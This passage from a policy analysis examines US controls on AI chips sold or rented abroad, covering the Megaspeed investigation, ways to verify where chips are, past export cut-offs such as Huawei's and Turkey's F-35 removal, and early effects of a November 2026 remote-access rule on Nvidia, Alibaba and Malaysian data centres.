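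Intermediaries make it harder to tell who uses the chips. A Singaporean broker could rent 800 GPUs and sublet them to a Chinese laboratory, while the data centre deals only with the broker and every contract is genuine. An investigator with the broker's bank records could probably reconstruct the arrangement, but BIS cannot simply order a foreign bank to hand them over. It would need help from the country where the bank operates, or from a supplier that could make its next sale conditional on disclosure.

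### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case concerns both where the company's chips are and who has been using them. The US government confirmed its investigation in November 2026, after the scandal around Jensen Huang drew attention to the company. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the official timeline. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, American and Singaporean officials carried out their on-site check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

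Suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips to China rests largely on a gap between two counts of its GPUs. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The other 50,000 could have gone to China, or they could have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them were diverted.

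| Question | What officials or researchers have reported | What nobody has established publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Nvidia catalogued about 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed reportedly imported | That the missing chips reached China |
| Who used them? | Megaspeed rented computing power to Chinese companies | That these rentals broke the rules then in force |
| Who owns the company? | C4ADS found an opaque group of owners who may have ties to China | That the Chinese state controls it |
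| Did it break the law? | The United States and Singapore are investigating | Any violation |

The authorities have disclosed no charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on the company despite repeated warnings. About two years after opening the investigation, with access to the seller's records and the buyer's premises, the US government has not said publicly where the 50,000 chips are, though officials may have evidence that they cannot publish during a criminal case. A register and regular location checks would have identified the missing chips by serial number within weeks, apart from any still in boxes, but would not have shown how the other 86,000 were being used.

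### What evidence would show that the rules are obeyed

A rise in prosecutions would not show how many chips are missing, since it can mean that smuggling has grown or that investigators have improved. A random sample would be much better evidence. BIS could draw 300 serial numbers from a register of all controlled chips sold to Malaysia and require each chip to sign a challenge, with an inspector present for some of them. If all 300 answered from the right place, BIS could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the registered chips were missing, because if 1 per cent or more were missing, the sample would include at least one of them about 95 times in 100 or more. The owners must not know the serial numbers in advance, and chips that are switched off would have to count as missing until someone found them.

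Chinese prices are a useful second source because smugglers cannot easily falsify them. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which would be surprising if the controls had made them scarce. Epoch AI puts black-market prices for restricted chips at up to twice the manufacturer's price. A growing premium would suggest tighter supply, though growing demand would have the same effect. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records should also narrow if fewer servers are crossing unrecorded.

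The number of licence applications is the best early test of whether a government can tell who uses chips remotely. The Institute for Progress estimated that overseas data centres supply about a quarter of China's computing capacity. If that is right and operators obey the November rule, then by 17 February 2027 BIS will have received applications covering most of that capacity, or Chinese companies will have lost access to a lot of it. BIS could publish the total computing power in those applications without naming any company. If the total is small and Chinese developers report no shortage, the estimate was wrong or the customers are using other names.

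Independent auditors could help tell these explanations apart by matching every chip at a data centre to a contract, a payment and an owner, and then interviewing a few customers about their work. Avellar notes that BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors. Until it has one, the evidence about who uses the chips will come mainly from companies that earn money by renting them out.

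## What earlier cut-offs achieved and what they cost

Even if auditors told BIS who rented every chip in Johor, officials would still have to decide whether cutting off a customer does enough good to justify the loss. In the four cases below, governments stopped goods that were already under contract. In each, the seller still had at least some of the goods, so these cases are better evidence about revoking licences than about controlling chips in a foreign data centre.

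| Case | What the buyer had ordered | What never arrived | How the government stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2020 | Reportedly up to 15 million phone chips from TSMC | About 5 to 6 million | The United States extended its rules to foreign-made chips |
| ASML's Chinese customers, 2023 | Lithography machines licensed for shipment that year | A small, unpublished number | The Netherlands revoked part of a licence |
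| Russia, 2014–15 | Two Mistral helicopter carriers from France for about €1.2 billion | Both ships | France withheld export permission, then ended the contract |
| Turkey, 2019 | The first of about 100 planned F-35 fighters | All of them, though the US had built several | The United States removed Turkey from the programme |

### Huawei

BIS put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and phone maker, on the Entity List in May 2019. TSMC could keep making chips that Huawei designed, because they contained too little American content for the EAR to cover. On 15 May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American equipment. Baker McKenzie reports that foreign foundries could still ship chips already in production until midnight on 14 September, about 120 days later, because BIS wanted to limit the harm to them. TSMC stopped taking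 new orders from Huawei but kept working on existing ones, according to a Nikkei report in the Taipei Times (2020).

Huawei had begun stockpiling long before the 120 days started. TechCentral's *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling 5G chips* (2020), a Bloomberg story, says TSMC raised its output of Huawei's base-station chips in late 2019 and shipped more than two million before the deadline, enough to supply Chinese phone networks through at least 2021. CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020) relays a Nikkei report that Huawei also had 18 months to two years' worth of Intel server processors and Xilinx programmable chips.

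Huawei had less success with its Kirin phone chips. Leaked figures in PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind* suggest that TSMC delivered about 8.8 million of the 15 million Huawei had ordered. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, passed on a telecoms expert's estimate of about 10 million, or half a year's supply. In August, BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) blocked Huawei from buying other designers' chips instead. The same rule ended a temporary licence that had let suppliers support Huawei equipment already in use.

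Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said that month that its phones had "no chip supply", as Barrett (2020) reported in Fortune. *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off* (Barrett, 2021) reports that Huawei's total revenue still grew by 3.8 per cent in 2020, to $136.7 billion. Revenue then fell by 29 per cent in 2021, and the consumer business shrank by half. Part of the fall came from Huawei's sale of its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, and from weak phone sales abroad since it lost Google's apps in 2019. But the network-equipment business, which had its two million chips in store, lost only about 7 per cent of its revenue in 2021, which suggests that the shortage of phone chips caused much of the fall.

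TSMC lost Huawei, which had reportedly provided about 14 per cent of its revenue in 2019. AnandTech's *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* reports that the company still expected little effect on revenue because other customers wanted the capacity. It was right, and its 2020 revenue rose by about 31 per cent in dollars.

BIS meanwhile licensed many American sales to Huawei. It granted 113 licences worth $61 billion in less than six months, according to records the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in 2021, though a licence's value is only the most a company may ship. In April 2024 Huawei launched a laptop with a new Intel processor, and Republicans in Congress complained. On 7 May the Commerce Department revoked some of Intel's and Qualcomm's licences with immediate effect. Intel told investors to expect quarterly revenue below the middle of its forecast range of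 $12.5 billion to $13.5 billion. Qualcomm had already expected its sales to Huawei to end that year. In 2025 Huawei released laptops with its own processor, made by the Chinese foundry SMIC.

Huawei's phones returned sooner than many people expected. In August 2023 the company launched the Mate 60 Pro with a 7-nanometre processor, also from SMIC. That December it began selling a laptop with a 5-nanometre chip from TSMC, though the chip at first looked like a further Chinese advance. *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop*, a report by TechInsights, which takes electronics apart, dates the chip's packaging to the 35th week of 2020, about two weeks before the deadline. Huawei had therefore kept some of its stockpile for more than three years.

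By 2024 Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, close to its 2020 peak of 891 billion, but its chips had not caught up. TechInsights found in December 2025 that SMIC's latest process, which Huawei used for a new phone, was still less dense than the 5-nanometre processes TSMC and Samsung already had in 2020. The cut-off therefore set Huawei's chip technology back by at least five years. State support and loyal Chinese customers helped the company survive, but a smaller firm might have failed.

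The control also failed to keep Huawei from getting silicon for AI chips. CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had used intermediaries to get more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, from TSMC for its Ascend AI processors. These were new orders, which TSMC would have had to refuse if it had known they were for Huawei. So a cut-off can fail after its deadline even when the foundry obeys it, because the foundry may not know who is ordering.

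### ASML's licence

The Dutch government announced in March 2023 that it would restrict exports of ASML's more advanced DUV lithography machines, and began requiring licences in September. It licensed ASML to keep supplying Chinese customers until the end of the year. On 1 January 2024 ASML disclosed that the government had recently revoked part of a licence covering two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked ASML to stop some of these deliveries.

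ASML said the decision affected a small number of customers in China, but did not name them or say whether it had returned any deposits. The machines cost tens of millions of euros each, and even one missing delivery could delay a production line. ASML's loss was too small to change its financial forecast. The company estimated that the wider restrictions, including new American ones, would affect 10 to 15 per cent of its sales to China in 2024.

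ASML's sales to China rose anyway, from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, when they made up more than a third of its revenue. Chinese chipmakers were buying older models they could still get, and ASML had machines available because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. The licence revocation stopped a different class of machine, so the rise in sales does not show that it was pointless. But China had already received months of licensed deliveries, and the revocation ended them only a few weeks early. SMIC continued to make 7-nanometre chips on the machines it had.

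### Russia's Mistral ships

In June 2011 France agreed to sell Russia two Mistral-class ships, which carry helicopters, landing craft and several hundred troops. The head of the Russian navy had said in 2009 that such a ship would have let his Black Sea fleet finish its part of the 2008 war with Georgia in 40 minutes instead of 26 hours. The first ship was almost complete when Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and about 400 Russian sailors arrived in Saint-Nazaire that summer to train on it.

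The EU's arms embargo of July 2014 did not block the sale, because it exempted contracts signed before 1 August, a form of contract sanctity that France had wanted. President François Hollande suspended delivery in November 2014 under pressure from the United States, Poland and the Baltic states. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reported that Moscow then asked for nearly €1.2 billion and that Paris offered less than €800 million. The two governments settled in August 2015 on about €950 million, which covered what Russia had paid and some of its other costs.

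France sold both ships to Egypt within weeks for roughly the same amount, and delivered them in 2016. It still had to pay for upkeep, for removing Russian equipment and for compensating the shipbuilder, so taxpayers and the state-backed export insurer lost money despite the resale. Russia got its money back but lost several years. In 2020 it laid down two similar ships at a yard in occupied Crimea, and neither had entered service by the end of 2025. The cancellation denied Russia the French ships but did not visibly change its policy in Ukraine. Nobody can isolate the cancellation's effect, because the EU imposed financial and energy sanctions in the same months.

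France had two advantages that BIS often lacks. The ships were still in a French port, and another navy was willing to pay nearly full price for them. France also treated the refund as part of the decision, whereas BIS leaves buyers and sellers to divide the loss between themselves.

### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 2002 as a partner. It planned to buy about 100 of the American stealth fighters, and its factories made more than 900 of the parts. In 2017 it agreed to buy S-400 air-defence missiles from Russia. American officials feared that the S-400's radar would gather data on how to detect the F-35, and warned Turkey to choose one or the other. The first missile components arrived on 12 July 2019, and the White House announced Turkey's removal from the programme five days later.

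Turkey had formally accepted its first aircraft in 2018, but none had left the United States, where its pilots were training. The Turkish government says it paid about $1.4 billion. By the end of 2025 it had received neither the aircraft nor any publicly announced refund. The Pentagon estimated in 2019 that Turkish companies would lose more than $9 billion of future work, and that moving production elsewhere would cost the United States $500 million to $600 million. It hoped to finish the move by March 2020, but Turkish factories kept supplying parts under existing contracts until about 2022, so removing Turkey as a supplier took much longer than withholding its aircraft.

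The threat failed in its main purpose, since Turkey kept the missiles, but withholding the aircraft did protect them from the risk that worried the Pentagon. Officials who threaten to cut off a customer should be clear whether they want to change its conduct or protect the goods, because a buyer may choose to lose the goods rather than be seen giving in.

### Did notice lead to stockpiling?

Huawei and ASML's Chinese customers had months to prepare and used them. Buyers of high-bandwidth memory also had time to stock up. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's memory because they expected American restrictions, which BIS imposed that December. According to CSIS, as relayed by the market research company TrendForce, Huawei's internal assessment was that it had enough memory for a full year of production. It may have bought much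 of this from Samsung through shell companies before the rule.

Cutting off supply without notice harms foundries. In 2020, BIS gave 120 days' notice, which protected TSMC from being left with half-finished wafers that nobody else could use. The delay also let Huawei obtain chips that it was still selling in 2023. In November 2026, BIS gave only three days' notice, and TSMC and Samsung had to suspend deliveries of custom chips. A government could reduce both problems by letting a foundry finish only the wafers already on the line at announcement, with a limit on quantity. The limit matters because Huawei had been filling TSMC's line for months before 15 May 2020, the date by which chips had to be in production to qualify for that year's exemption.

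Customers cannot stockpile rented computing power, but existing customers can use it until 17 February 2027 and keep the models they train. A Chinese company renting 800 H100s, just above the threshold, could use about 1.7 million chip-hours in the 90 days before that deadline. That is about three-fifths of the 2.8 million chip-hours, on the similar H800, that DeepSeek reported for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024, though newer models need much more computing power.

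### Did allied buyers change suppliers?

Turkey has only partly made up for losing the F-35 in 2019. It developed its own fighter, the KAAN, which first flew in 2024, and in October 2025 it ordered 20 Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain. It also arranged to buy new F-16s from the United States. The first KAANs depend on American engines, so Turkey still needs Washington's permission to obtain them. In September 2025 its foreign minister complained that the engine licences were stuck in Congress.

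Other allies seem to have regarded Turkey's removal as a problem for Turkey alone. Poland, Finland, Switzerland, Germany, the Czech Republic, Greece and Romania all signed F-35 contracts between 2020 and 2024. Doubts spread in 2025, when Spain ruled out the F-35 in favour of European aircraft and Portugal's defence minister questioned whether his country could rely on the United States. By then, the Trump administration's treatment of its allies, including its claims on Greenland, probably mattered more than Turkey's removal in 2019. France's reputation also survived, and Egypt and Qatar both ordered Rafale fighters in 2015 while the Russian ships were still tied up in Saint-Nazaire.

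Buyers with no plans to buy Russian missiles or annex a neighbour's territory had reason to think they would not be cut off. A control that applies to whole categories of lawful customers gives more of them a reason to switch suppliers. After the United States put commercial satellites under its arms-export rules in 1999, an alternative took years to emerge and depended on a capable rival. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space marketed satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched several of them.

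US AI chips do not yet have such a rival outside China. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors, but her ministry withdrew the statement the next day. In July Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered small numbers of older Ascend chips to customers in the Gulf and Thailand but had not signed a deal. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and Chinese customers wanted those. Huawei's supply over the next few years will therefore be a better guide to whether Malaysia might switch than the Malaysian government's present loyalty.

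### Nvidia's position in China

Nvidia sold more to China after the controls began than before. The figures below include gaming chips and come from its annual reports, which until then grouped sales mainly by the customer's billing location.

| Financial year ending in January | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
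| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

Nvidia's revenue from China more than doubled over the period because the company kept designing chips that stayed below the limits. China's share of its revenue fell mostly because the worldwide AI boom made sales elsewhere grow even faster, though exporters sometimes blame the controls.

The sharper break came in 2025, when both governments intervened. Washington stopped sales of the H20 to China in April, and by September Chinese regulators were telling large technology companies not to buy a newer chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. In October Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. That may have described new sales at the time, but it was an exaggeration. A few months earlier, the broker Bernstein had estimated that Nvidia's share would fall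 from 66 per cent in 2024 to 54 per cent in 2025, and had forecast that Chinese suppliers would hold 55 per cent of the market by 2027.

Chinese policy has continued to hold back sales since Washington allowed the H200. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, about 2 per cent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At $25,000 each they would be worth $15 billion, more than six times Nvidia's licensed sales to China that quarter, so either the count is too high or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sold. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*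 (2026) reports the view of CSET's Jacob Feldgoise that China had largely refused delivery before Nvidia stopped shipping.

Chinese buyers turned to domestic chips partly because of American controls, as exporters argue. But China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and Alibaba founded its chip unit, T-Head, in 2018, years before the first AI-chip controls. Chinese companies also kept ordering Nvidia's chips whenever both governments allowed it, and rented them abroad when either government blocked the orders. They switched to domestic chips because both Washington and Beijing forced them to.

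Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, now says the change is going faster than he expected. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that he told investors on 19 November that Alibaba was already using its own chips to train its next Qwen model, and that after 2027 T-Head would probably supply the vast majority of its new AI chips. He expects cloud profit margins to improve by 2028 as Alibaba buys fewer chips from others. Wu has a reason to be optimistic in public, because T-Head had confidentially applied for a Hong Kong listing earlier that month, as The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports. T-Head needs a foundry to make its chips, and the November rule made it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC or Samsung.

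### The first weeks of the November 2026 rule

Alibaba's data-centre plans are the best early evidence of the rule's effect on Chinese buyers. In September the company announced that it would expand its global capacity to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032. Two months later Wu acknowledged that the restrictions would affect construction and create uncertainty for products and services in the coming year, according to the columnist Fong in *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole*. HeadTopics' *US Approves Nvidia and AMD GPU Sales to Chinese Military-Linked Entities*, a weaker source, reports that he also said the company might lower the 20-gigawatt target. The Associated Press gave a milder account, in which the rules could affect some overseas expansion and Alibaba was still assessing them.

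Alibaba did not change its financial targets. It had just reported cloud and AI revenue 53 per cent higher than a year earlier, and still expected growth of 30 to 45 per cent in the year from April 2027. The rule might hurt the company badly after 2027 without affecting those figures.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, was blunter about the near term, saying that training schedules for the company's next AI models would probably suffer, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. He also expected all Chinese companies to depend on domestic chips in the longer run. Together, his remarks roughly describe what happened to Huawei, which suffered an early loss and then a slower recovery on worse hardware. The Institute for Progress had estimated that rented overseas chips could supply a third of China's AI computing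 power by the end of 2027, so the early loss could be large. But an executive explaining a delay to investors has an incentive to blame Washington, and no one outside Tencent can check how far behind its models are.

The rule affected sellers' partners sooner. In late November Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story published by CNA. The rule did not require a complete halt, since American-owned buyers are exempt. An executive at a cloud provider told the newspaper that "no one knows how to apply for this licence". It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

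The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) reports that shares in YTL Power, a Malaysian company with a large data-centre business, fell 10.4 per cent on 26 November, while the wider market rose by more than 1 per cent. The paper describes the 90-day deadline as applying to every Malaysian operator, but it applies only to those already renting to restricted customers above the threshold. If investors also believed it applied to every operator, the fall in share prices may overstate the harm.

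Landlords lost tenants as well. On 24 November BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. According to The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*, the Singapore data-centre company DayOne then told its lenders that it was ending contracts with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, which rented 18 megawatts. DayOne's plan to sell shares in the United States is on hold. The Entity List designation would probably have ended these contracts even without the remote-access rule.

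Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told a conference in early December that the rule would not affect the company's forecast of 75 per cent revenue growth in the year to January 2028, as The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama* reports. She also said that cloud providers who had planned to serve Chinese customers were largely finding others. The investment bank Jefferies had forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. That is 10 to 14 per cent of a year's data-centre revenue if sales continue at the latest quarter's $107.6 billion.

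Kress has the better argument while chips are scarce. TSMC replaced Huawei's orders in 2020 because chips were scarce then too. But a replacement customer for Nvidia does not help the operator whose loan depended on ByteDance, or the Malaysian company whose servers are in a Dell warehouse. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told The Straits Times (*"Sudden chill amid a boom"*, 2026) that "capital has not fled the market, but has become more selective". If demand for AI chips weakens before operators find new customers, Nvidia will bear some of the loss too.
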